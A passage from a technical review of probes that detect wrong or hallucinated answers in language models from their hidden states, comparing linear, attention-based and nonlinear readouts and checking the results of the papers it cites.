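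They made two changes to the usual method. One was to use an attention probe with a single head. The other concerned the training label. The usual label is 1 or 0, depending on whether the model's greedy answer is wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones, which they call a soft target. If the greedy answer is right but seven of the ten samples are wrong, the usual label is 0 and the soft target is 0.7. The cross-entropy loss accepts such fractions. For a target y and a prediction p it is

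−[y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)],

which is smallest when p = y.

They argue for soft targets because a label from one sampled answer is a crude measure of how likely the model is to get the question wrong. The share of wrong answers among ten samples is an unbiased estimate of that probability, and they prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same ten correctness labels has lower variance. The proof assumes that the labels are correct. An automatic checker that consistently rejected correct paraphrases would bias the target no matter how many answers they sampled.

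Their linear baseline is not a single-token probe. It averages the last-layer states of all prompt tokens and applies a linear function to the average. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models:

| Dataset | Mean-pooled linear probe | Attention probe, usual labels | Attention probe, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 |
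| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 |

Miftakhova and Zaytsev say that attention probes beat linear probes by up to 23.1 AUROC points (0.231), but no pair of results in their main table differs by that much. With the usual labels for both probes, the largest difference is 18.3 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD. Adding soft targets to the attention probe raises this difference to 21.5 points.

The attention probe scored higher than the linear probe in 14 of the 15 comparisons that used the usual labels. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA, where the linear probe scored 0.569 and the attention probe 0.544. Qwen2.5-3B was also the exception when the probes read the finished answer, with 0.656 for the linear probe and 0.628 for the attention probe.

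An additional test on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro shows a clearer failure. For Qwen2.5-3B, the attention probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 both before and after the answer, while the linear probe reached about 0.64. A probe that gives every question the same score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Training probably failed. Lack of information can't explain the result, because an attention probe with a query of zero is a mean-pooled probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attention probe did better than the linear probe (0.744 to 0.692), but soft targets lowered its AUROC to 0.570.

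Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results on BoolQ's yes/no questions contradict their claim that attention has no advantage on tasks with a single-token answer, such as multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Before the answer, attention raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B from 0.697 to 0.920, a larger gain than any in the main table.

### Tokens, training targets or capacity

The final method improves on the baseline by an average of 0.113 across the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Replacing mean pooling with attention accounts for 0.086 of this gain, and the soft targets account for the other 0.027. The 0.027 figure is less certain than it looks, because for two of the five models on HotpotQA, the usual labels and the soft targets gave the same AUROC to all four printed digits, which would rarely happen with separately trained probes.

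The 0.086 gain comes from weighting tokens differently, not from reading more of them, since the mean-pooled baseline also reads every token in the prompt. SQuAD prompts contain a whole paragraph, most of which probably has little to do with whether the model will fail, so averaging may have hurt the baseline much as it did in the twenty-token example. Miftakhova and Zaytsev did not compare attention with a linear probe at the last prompt token, which avoids that averaging, so their results don't show how much the usual single-token probe misses.

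Two other differences may contribute. The baseline always reads the last layer, whereas attention probes often did best at an intermediate one when Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared layers. The attention probe also has about twice as many parameters, since it learns q as well as w. The increase is small, but the probe's output is a nonlinear function of the states, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of this nonlinearity from that of better use of the tokens.

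Error detection can improve substantially even when the probe still reads only one token. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted trained vectors into the model's input and kept the readout as one weighted sum at one token. At the second-to-last token of the finished answer, this raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.113 over an ordinary linear probe at the same position. The largest gain, from 0.755 to 0.868, was for the 32-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. The gain was statistically clear in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With five inserted vectors, the method has about six times as many trainable parameters as a linear probe, and the vectors also change the model's own computation.

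The extra capacity helped less on questions from an unfamiliar dataset. Mrykhin and Malykh also trained on two datasets and tested on a third, using Gemma 3 12B. The inserted vectors raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.625 on trivia but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.516 on school maths.

Meyoyan and Del Corro's experiments isolate the effect of the readout better, though their task was detecting toxic prompts. They compared three readouts, each with access to every token at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Performance is given as F1, which combines the share of toxic prompts found with the share of flagged prompts that were actually toxic.

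| Readout | Trained parameters | F1, test data like the training data | F1, trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or maximum pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

Multi-head self-attention lets the tokens exchange information before the probe pools them. Every row has the same input, so the 11-point difference between the first and last rows comes from the readout and its training. The difference was larger when the training data came from another dataset, so the bigger readouts did more than memorise their training prompts. But a 35-million-parameter readout may work out the answer itself instead of finding one the model had already computed. Control tasks, which use arbitrary labels, are one way to check how much a probe can learn by itself.

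Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, give a cleaner estimate of how much additional tokens help. For two of their 23 baselines, they trained Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network on the same answers and labels, once using the last token's state and once using the mean over tokens. Qwen3.5-9B produced the answers, either from memory or with a relevant passage in the prompt. Training used three sets of questions that require several facts, and the other three sets in the table were used only for testing.

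| Test questions | From memory, last token | From memory, mean | With passage, last token | With passage, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sets as training | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| PopQA | 0.860 | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Natural Questions | 0.756 | 0.785 | 0.805 | 0.847 |
| TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.856 | 0.883 |

Averaging helped in every row, by about 0.01 on the question sets used in training and by 0.016 to 0.042 on new ones. The prompt in this study asked for only the final answer, so the answers were short and had few irrelevant tokens to add noise. Averaging did not help on every individual dataset. For HotpotQA questions with a passage, the last token gave 0.760 and the mean 0.726, though that test set contained only about 66 wrong answers.

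Liu and colleagues trained an encoder that processes neighbouring tokens together, then pools the question and the answer separately, by both mean and maximum. On the question sets used in training, and using only hidden states, it scored 0.834 when the model answered from memory and 0.929 when the model was given a passage. Both scores are about 0.04 higher than the mean-pooled network's, whereas replacing the last token with the mean added about 0.01. For short answers, much of the improvement over a last-token probe therefore seems to come from how the readout processes the tokens.

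### Where the evidence is

Liu and colleagues studied which parts of the text and which internal signals indicate whether an answer is correct. Besides hidden states, they used statistics of the model's token probabilities, measurements of what each layer adds to the hidden state, and attention patterns between parts of the text. Their detector, BEATRICE, combines encoders trained on different sets of these signals. On the question sets used for training, it reached an AUROC of 0.839 when the model answered from memory and 0.932 when the model was given a passage.

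To locate the evidence, Liu and colleagues set all signals to zero in one part of the text and retrained the detector. Removing the answer tokens lowered the detector's performance by about 0.01 when the model answered from memory and by about 0.02 when it was given a passage. Removing the question or the passage lowered it by at most 0.006. They conclude that the usable signal is concentrated in the answer.

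The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Answer tokens matter most, but without them the detector would still reach about 0.83 (a figure quoted from memory), so other signals can provide nearly all of its performance. One reason is that the prompt may reveal the question's difficulty and, under greedy decoding, already determines the answer. Some information about the answer may also remain after the answer tokens are removed, because the signals at question tokens include how much attention they received from the answer tokens. A retrained detector can use other signals instead, so a small loss in performance shows that the answer tokens are replaceable, not that they contain little information.

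Liu and colleagues also asked whether the four kinds of signal make different mistakes. They set each detector's cut-off so that it flagged as many answers as were actually wrong. The detectors based on other signals correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector misclassified. Random guessing would do at least as well, so this result does not show that the other signals add information. When a detector flags as many answers as are wrong, its missed errors and false alarms are equal in number. If 70 percent of answers are wrong and a second detector flags 70 percent at random, it will catch 70 percent of the first detector's missed errors and clear 30 percent of its false alarms, which corrects half of its mistakes overall.

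A second signal is useful only if a detector can tell when to trust it over the first, so the measured benefit of combining signals is much smaller than the share of corrected mistakes suggests. On the training question sets, BEATRICE gained 0.005 over hidden states alone when the model answered from memory and 0.003 when it was given a passage. On the other sets, the statistically clear gains were between 0.016 and 0.021. These gains are about as large as those from mean pooling, and both were larger on unfamiliar questions.

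### Finding errors in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of correct details and a few invented ones, so a single right-or-wrong label describes it poorly. A probe can instead score every token and combine the scores over short stretches of text.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, combined token scores to detect errors in names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. They asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity by web search. Entities the search did not support counted as errors. A linear probe scored each token from its hidden state at a layer 95 percent of the way up the model, and each entity received the highest score among its tokens.

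The maximum makes sense here because an entity, like the wrong date for the Suez Canal, may be wrong at only one token. If every token in "born in 2002" had the label "wrong", the probe would have to raise its score at "born", where nothing has gone wrong yet. Obeso and colleagues therefore used a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on each entity's highest score).

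During training, ω rose from 0 to 1. At first, every token helped train the probe, which kept learning stable. Later, the probe had to give a high score to only one token in a wrong entity, but a low score to every token in a correct one.

On LongFact, a set of requests for detailed factual answers, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B. The best baseline, which measured the uncertainty of the model's output, reached 0.760 and 0.714. The probes did equally well on medical questions that were not part of their training. When Obeso and colleagues also trained small adjustments to the model's earlier layers, the AUROC on LongFact rose to 0.894 and 0.905. The adjustments change the hidden states that the probe reads, but the probe still takes the maximum over the same tokens, so this is another gain from additional capacity.

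They also tried taking the maximum over a whole answer, on maths problems with no entities to mark. The linear probes scored 0.845 on the smaller model and 0.864 on the larger one, although they had not been trained on maths. On the smaller model, this was no better than the 0.852 scored by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers.

Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, although both were the same kind of linear probe and had the same limit on training examples. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Short trivia answers contain one entity in a predictable place, so training on them does little to train a probe to ignore the rest of a long text. Results on short question-answering datasets may therefore be a poor guide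 to how well a probe detects errors in a multi-paragraph reply.

Noise in the labels limits how precisely these scores can be interpreted. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84 percent of 50 entities. In a separate test, the labelling process found 80.6 percent of the errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages and wrongly marked 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. The method is also poorly suited to false statements about real things, such as a claim that one existing company bought another, because no single entity in them is invented. Mathematical reasoning poses the same difficulty. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, address it with a separate fine-tuned model that takes the text as input instead of the original model's hidden states.

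An AUROC near 0.87 still means many false alarms in a long answer. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B found 65 percent of wrong entities at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of correct ones. In an answer with 36 correct entities and 4 wrong ones, it would flag on average two or three of the wrong entities and three or four of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider even their better, adjusted probes too unreliable for practical use. When they stopped a model from answering if any token's score passed a threshold, reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of its correct answers.

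A nonlinear probe at each token might do better than a linear one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.953 on LongFact for a small neural network and 0.902 for a linear probe, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the paper's table lists an accuracy identical to the AUROC, to four digits, for each probe. The two measures would rarely agree so closely, so one column is probably a copying error. The result is therefore weak evidence that a linear probe misses anything at a given token.

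## What a linear readout can miss

A linear probe ranks answers by one weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so it detects errors only if they tend to shift that sum. Right and wrong answers can differ in ways that no weighted sum picks up. If language models encode their errors this way, a linear probe will understate how much information about errors a hidden state contains, even at the best token and layer. Such signals are easy to construct in theory, but the evidence that they matter in real models is weak.

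### Two signals that no weighted sum detects

The first example is an exclusive-or pattern, in which two facts together determine the label but neither is informative alone. Suppose a model answers questions about when the Suez Canal (1869) and the Panama Canal (1914) opened. One number in its hidden state, x₁, is 1 if the question is about Suez and −1 if it is about Panama. Another, x₂, is 1 if the model answers 1869 and −1 if it answers 1914. The four combinations are equally common.

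| Question and answer | x₁ | x₂ | Label | Weighted sum | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1869 | 1 | 1 | Right | w₁ + w₂ | 1 |
| Panama, 1914 | −1 | −1 | Right | −(w₁ + w₂) | 1 |
| Suez, 1914 | 1 | −1 | Wrong | w₁ − w₂ | −1 |
| Panama, 1869 | −1 | 1 | Wrong | −(w₁ − w₂) | −1 |

Switching both answers in any pair of a wrong and a right answer to the other canal and the other year keeps their labels but changes the sign of both weighted sums, which reverses their order. The sum therefore ranks exactly half the pairs correctly (counting ties as half), so the AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights. The product x₁x₂ separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

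A probe that fails this way can still have above-chance accuracy. With both weights equal to 1, the two wrong answers score 0 and the right ones score 2 and −2. A rule that flags every answer scoring below 1 as wrong classifies three of the four cases correctly, although the AUROC is still 0.5.

The model may also do the multiplication itself. If a later layer computes whether the year matches the canal and stores the result as a third number, a linear probe at that layer can detect every error, even if a linear probe a few layers earlier could not.

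In the second example, right and wrong answers have the same average state but a different spread. Suppose the state has two independent numbers, each with a mean of 0. Each has a variance of 1 for right answers and 4 for wrong ones, perhaps because answers can go wrong in many directions. Any weighted sum is symmetric around 0 for both groups, so its AUROC is again 0.5.

The length of the vector does much better. Its square, x₁² + x₂², follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 for right answers and 8 for wrong ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer therefore has a longer vector than a randomly chosen right one with probability 8/(8 + 2), so the AUROC is 0.8. The likelihood ratio of wrong to right is ¼·exp(3(x₁² + x₂²)/8), which rises with length, so no other readout can beat 0.8. With ten such numbers instead of two, length would reach 0.98 and a linear readout would still be at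 chance.

### Usable information

In both examples the hidden state contains information about the error, but a linear probe can extract none of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that fits this situation. They fix a family of readouts, V, and ask how much the hidden state helps the best member of that family:

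usable information = (lowest average loss in V without the hidden state) − (lowest average loss in V with it).

When half the answers are wrong, the best prediction without the hidden state is 0.5 for every answer, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A linear readout does no better in either example, so the usable information for the linear family is 0. In the canal example, a family that includes the product x₁x₂ can reduce the loss to almost 0, so the usable information is about 0.69. In the second example, a logistic regression on the squared length has a loss of 0.52, so the usable information is 0.17.

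If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which processing can never increase. For a smaller family, processing can increase usable information, as when a later layer computes whether the year matches the canal. A linear probe can therefore score low at a layer even if the model has the information, because the score measures only what a linear readout can use there.

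The definition refers to the best readout in the family, but a researcher has to train one on limited data. A neural-network probe can therefore score lower than a linear probe, even though it can imitate one almost exactly. It can also score higher by computing the error itself instead of reading it from the language model's activations.

### When a weighted sum is enough

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when a linear probe is the best possible readout. They study probes for social bias, which predict a demographic attribute from the hidden state, but the mathematics is the same for errors. Suppose that the states of both groups follow Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The logarithm of each Gaussian density contains a term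 that is quadratic in the state. When the covariance is the same, these terms cancel in the likelihood ratio, which leaves a weighted sum with weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the mean shift, the difference between the average states of wrong and right answers. No readout of any kind can then do better than this sum.

The best weights usually point in a different direction from δ. Suppose that a state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. The first is higher by 1 on average for wrong answers, and the second has the same mean in both groups. A probe that reads only the first number, which is the direction of the mean shift, has an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The best weighted sum, x₁ − 0.8x₂, uses the second number to cancel part of the noise in the first and has an AUROC of 0.88. A linear readout can therefore make full use of the second number, even though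 that number alone does not help detect wrong answers.

If the covariances differ, as in the example with variances of 1 and 4, the quadratic terms remain and a linear readout loses the information they carry. Hai and Li describe curvature as another cause of loss. If the states lie on a sphere of radius R, two groups that are a distance r apart along the surface are only 2R·sin(r/2R) apart in a straight line, and never more than 2R, and a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance. Hai and Li report that they used neural networks and other nonlinear probes to confirm that this ceiling applies only to linear readouts.

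Real hidden states may not satisfy any of these assumptions, so researchers test for nonlinear signals by training a neural network on the same states and comparing its AUROC with a linear probe's.

### A neural network that beat a linear probe

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report the most cited gain of this kind in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They probed models before the models answered, at the tokens that close the user's message and open the model's reply. One model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings. They sampled five answers to each maths problem and counted the model as successful if the most common answer was correct. To predict success, they trained a linear probe and a neural network probe with a hidden layer of 256 units.

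| Reasoning effort | Share of problems solved (MATH) | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the signal less linearly separable but leaves it in the hidden state, where a nonlinear probe can partly recover it. The AUROCs in the table are averages over three test sets, however, and the separate results for high effort tell a different story:

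| Test set | Problems | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The neural network did worse than the linear probe on the two large test sets. Its entire advantage comes from AIME, where the model solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3 percent) and failed two. Matching each failure with each success gives 56 pairs. The linear probe ordered 21 of them correctly and the neural network about 48, so the headline result depends on the ranking of two problems.

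Hai and Li give the variance of AUROC for a probe with no information as (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀), where n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of right ones. With two wrong answers and 28 right ones, the standard deviation is 0.21, so such a probe could easily score 0.375, and a score of 0.858 would not be very surprising. In other tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, linear probes for the same model at high effort scored 0.679 on AIME problems when trained on MATH, 0.214 when trained on GSM8K and 0.286 when trained on AIME.

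The evidence that the linear probe declines has the same weakness. On the 5,000 MATH problems, its AUROC was 0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort, so longer reasoning did not make success harder to predict with a linear probe. AUROC fell by 0.087 on GSM8K and by 0.356 on AIME, so most of the average drop from 0.78 to 0.64 also comes from AIME, the smallest test set.

The neural network clearly outperformed the linear probe in one other case. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, its AUROC was 0.75 against 0.68 when the target was success on a single greedy answer. When the target was the majority of five answers, the linear probe did better, with 0.85 against 0.77. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because an AUROC needs at least one success and one failure, and this model solved none of the AIME 2025 problems with greedy decoding and only one by majority vote.

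Most of the remaining comparisons favour the linear probe. On programming problems it was ahead for all six models or effort settings, by 0.01 to 0.35. The widest gap was for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where the neural network reached only 0.56. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained both kinds of probe on 640 competition problems to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, the linear probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true shares, compared with only 0.11 for the neural network. If high effort had moved the signal into a nonlinear form, the neural network should have had an advantage here too. However, the network may have had too little training data, since its first layer alone has hundreds of thousands of weights.

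A few of the neural network's scores may also have been copied incorrectly. With greedy decoding, both probes have the same AUROC on GSM8K to three digits for each of two Qwen models, which is unlikely for separately trained probes on more than a thousand problems.

Apart from this, the main evidence for a nonlinear gain is Liang and Wang's result on long answers, which is doubtful for a similar reason.

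### The comparison on prepared answers

The best evidence against a large nonlinear signal comes from the paired-example setting. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. One was TruthfulQA. The other two, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, contain dialogue replies, some of which include made-up or unsupported information. The probes read the last token at the best-scoring layer. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

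| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean shift | 0.834 |
| Mean shift plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |

The mean shift alone gives a fairly good detector. Wrong and right answers lie about 1.5 standard deviations apart along it, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.86 if the scores were Gaussian. But the other directions add 0.118, so the paper's title is a little too strong. More accurately, the mean shift provides the signal and the other directions help cancel noise, as the second number did in the example with correlated numbers.

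Linear discriminant analysis directly estimates the best weights for this purpose, Σ⁻¹δ. With about 4,000 numbers in each state, Σ has about 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from several thousand examples. Shrinkage stabilises the estimate by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. Discriminant analysis with shrinkage closed 73 percent of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. Lee and colleagues infer that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating covariance, and suggest that non-Gaussian structure may explain part of the rest. A linear readout can nevertheless close the whole gap, because logistic regression with a penalty is linear.

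Only the last row of the table tests for a nonlinear signal. The neural network's result was within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression's in all nine combinations, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The network took the full hidden state as input, so it could in principle have detected an exclusive-or pattern or a difference in spread.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the linear probe is trained. Lee and colleagues repeated the test on instruction-tuned versions of the models, where the neural network reached 0.950. A linear probe with a weak penalty reached 0.935, and one with a penalty a thousand times stronger reached 0.957. Testing only the weak penalty would have shown a nonlinear gain of 0.015, which disappears with the stronger penalty.

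The state could still hold a faint nonlinear signal despite a difference of only 0.002, because scores this high leave little room for improvement. If an independent nonlinear signal could detect errors with an AUROC of 0.60 by itself, and both scores were Gaussian, the best combination would raise the AUROC from 0.952 to only 0.954. A nonlinear signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would raise it to 0.969, which the comparison should have revealed if the neural network had learned to use the signal. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong independent nonlinear signal in these data, but weak evidence against a faint one.

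Lee and colleagues offer a second argument against a difference in spread. They computed the variance of the states along their 20 most variable directions, separately for right and wrong answers, and found that the two lists of variances had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. But a correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. If the variances were 10, 5 and 1 for right answers and 40, 20 and 4 for wrong ones, the correlation would be exactly 1, and the length of the vector would still help separate them. The lists also don't show whether the directions are the same in both groups.

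Cho and colleagues tested the length of the vector by itself and found an AUROC of 0.51 for GPT-2, 0.61 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.62 for Mistral-7B. Any uniform difference in spread like the one in the example is therefore small. This test could miss a difference confined to a few directions, because it would hardly affect the total length.

They also compared a linear probe with several nonlinear classifiers on nine models and found no gain above 0.02. The classifiers included a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels each answer from the ten most similar answers. Some classifiers scored more than 0.02 below the linear probe, although the paper describes them all as within 0.02 of it. For example, one based on distance to the convex hull of each group scored 0.808 on Qwen2-1.5B, against 0.859 for the linear probe.

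For Qwen2-7B, fitting a separate covariance matrix to each group, which allows for any difference in spread between two Gaussians, raised the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.921. This gain is small compared with the variation of about 0.04 between folds of the data. In another test, describing each group by two average states instead of one lowered the AUROC to 0.886, though it would help with an exclusive-or pattern, where right and wrong answers each form two clusters.

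These tests are weaker than they look because all of the classifiers used eight directions that Cho and colleagues had chosen for their linear relationship with the label. In the canal example, neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with whether the answer is right, and the same is true of both numbers in the example with different spreads. Selecting for a linear relationship would include such directions only by chance, so it would discard most of any purely nonlinear signal before the classifiers were compared. Lee and colleagues' neural network was not limited to directions selected this way, so their results are better evidence on this point, even though they cover fewer models.

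### Removing the mean difference

Both papers also report that removing a single direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. Lee and colleagues removed the mean shift, and the average AUROC fell to 0.499. Cho and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for the direction whose removal most harms a linear classifier, and AUROCs on five models fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51. These results do not necessarily show that the direction contained the whole signal.

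In *LEACE*, which presents a method for erasing a concept from hidden states, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that if the average state is the same for right and wrong answers, no linear readout can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. This holds for cross-entropy and every other convex loss. A linear readout can therefore miss a difference between right and wrong answers that leaves the average state unchanged.

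Suppose two groups of answers have the same average state, μ, and a linear readout gives each answer the score s = w·h + b. Cross-entropy is a convex function of this score, so the average loss within each group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score. That average is w·μ + b for both groups, so a readout that gives every answer this score has a loss at least as low as the original readout. Training a linear probe therefore can't achieve a lower loss than a constant score, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

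The theorem is about the loss, so hand-picked weights can still give an AUROC above 0.5 when the score distributions are skewed. For example, if right answers always score 0, and wrong answers score 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both groups average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression would not find these weights, because minimising the loss would make it predict the same probability for every answer.

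Lee and colleagues estimated the direction of the mean shift on the training part of each split, so removing it made the two averages of the training data exactly equal. Their description of the analysis indicates that the detector was logistic regression without a penalty, which is linear. It therefore had nothing left to fit, so the score of 0.499 followed from the design of the test.

A large nonlinear signal could have survived the removal. The earlier example, with variances of 1 and 4, could include a third number that is higher on average for wrong answers. Removing that number would reduce every trained linear detector to an AUROC of 0.5, as in the experiments, but the length of the remaining vector would still have an AUROC of 0.8. To rule out such a signal, a researcher would have to train a nonlinear readout on the states after the removal and find that it also performed at chance.

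The collapse is also weak evidence about how many directions a linear readout uses. In the example with correlated numbers, removing the mean shift leaves only the second number, which is useless alone, although using it alongside the first had raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. Cho and colleagues similarly note that removing one direction is enough to erase any two-valued label linearly, so successful erasure doesn't show whether the signal occupied one dimension or eight.

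Lee and colleagues cite the collapse as one reason to think the mean shift is a genuine sign of hallucination, but the theorem applies to any difference in means, including one caused by style or wording. Their other checks are more relevant. For example, answer length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of at most 0.61.

The result depends on which direction is removed. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats. After 32 rounds, Cho and colleagues still measured AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75. This is consistent with the collapse after removing one well-chosen direction, because a good classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the mean shift. In the example with correlated numbers, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8) and the mean shift is (1, 0). Removing the first direction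 leaves 62 percent of the mean shift's length, and a new linear probe would still reach an AUROC of 0.63.

### Generated answers and mixed questions

The strongest evidence for linearity comes from prepared answers, but the mean shift measured on them does not carry over to answers that a model writes itself. Lee and colleagues ran a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 817 TruthfulQA questions, 370 of which the model answered wrongly. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared answers. The mean shift from the prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones. The mean shifts from the prepared and generated answers pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of −0.095 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

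Cho and colleagues found a smaller drop on multiple-choice questions, where they could check the model's answers exactly. Their detector for Qwen2-7B compared each state with the average state for right answers and the average state for wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.957 on prepared answers and 0.688 on the model's own choices, with about 200 examples in each test.

Both drops show that a direction learned in one setting fits the other badly. A linear probe trained on generated answers might still find a different direction that works well, so the drops don't show that the signal in those answers is nonlinear. Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on generated answers and reached AUROCs as high as 0.95. We can't tell from the figure of 0.477 whether a neural network would have done better. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results are more direct evidence on that question, since they also used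 the models' own answers and usually found no advantage for the neural network.

Nonlinearity may still matter more for generated answers, because they contain many kinds of error. Lee and colleagues found that the mean shifts of their three datasets had an average pairwise cosine of only about 0.12. When they split TruthfulQA by question category, the mean shifts of the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. They suggest that different types of hallucination have different directions. However, the datasets also differ in format, and splitting a single dataset cannot rule out format as the cause of the low cosine between datasets.

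If errors on one topic raise a number in the hidden state and errors on another topic lower it, the pooled data form an exclusive-or pattern of topic and shift. A linear probe could then work well on each topic alone but fail on the pooled data. Cho and colleagues found a hint of such a reversal. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, so they tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached at least 0.977.

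If two types of error shift the state along directions at right angles to each other, a linear probe can add the two directions together and detect both. Cho and colleagues found that the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were nearly at right angles (absolute cosine 0.08), so one weighted sum may work for both sets despite the reversed scores. When they trained linear probes on several question sets and tested on another, average AUROC rose from 0.660 with TruthfulQA alone to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, and from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral-7B. It stayed at 0.50 for the smallest GPT-2 model, so varied training data are not always sufficient.

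A linear probe can also score low on generated answers because many of the states contain no evidence of the error. Hai and Li studied the equivalent problem for social bias. Their linear probes had AUROCs close to 1.0 on paired sentences that all mentioned a demographic attribute, but between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic text, where many sentences mentioned none. They show that if only a share α of the examples carries evidence, the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − α)²/2, even when that evidence is perfectly clear. For α = 0.3, the limit is 0.755. The limit applies to neural networks as well as linear probes, so if only 30 percent of a model's answers leave any evidence of whether they are right, a neural network could barely improve on a linear probe that scores 0.75.

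## Whether a stronger probe finds the model's information or does its own work

A stronger probe can compute the answer itself from whatever the hidden states preserve of the text, and score as well as a probe that reads what the model has already computed. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish the two, and further tests are needed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if hidden states preserve the text, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 43". The states at those tokens identify the numbers, whether or not the model has computed anything about the error. A large probe network trained on many thousands of labelled sums could learn to add, and would then flag mistakes in sums it had never seen. Its high score would show only that the states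 record which numbers were in the text.

The objection that a stronger probe does its own work is weaker for isolated facts. A probe can't learn when the Suez Canal opened from training on other questions. If it flags 1867 as wrong, it is either using information in the model or relying on a general cue, such as how obscure the question is.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between learning a task and finding it in the states. They hold that probing should estimate mutual information, which is how much the states reduce uncertainty about the label. For any probe,

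information ≥ (uncertainty about the label) − (the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data).

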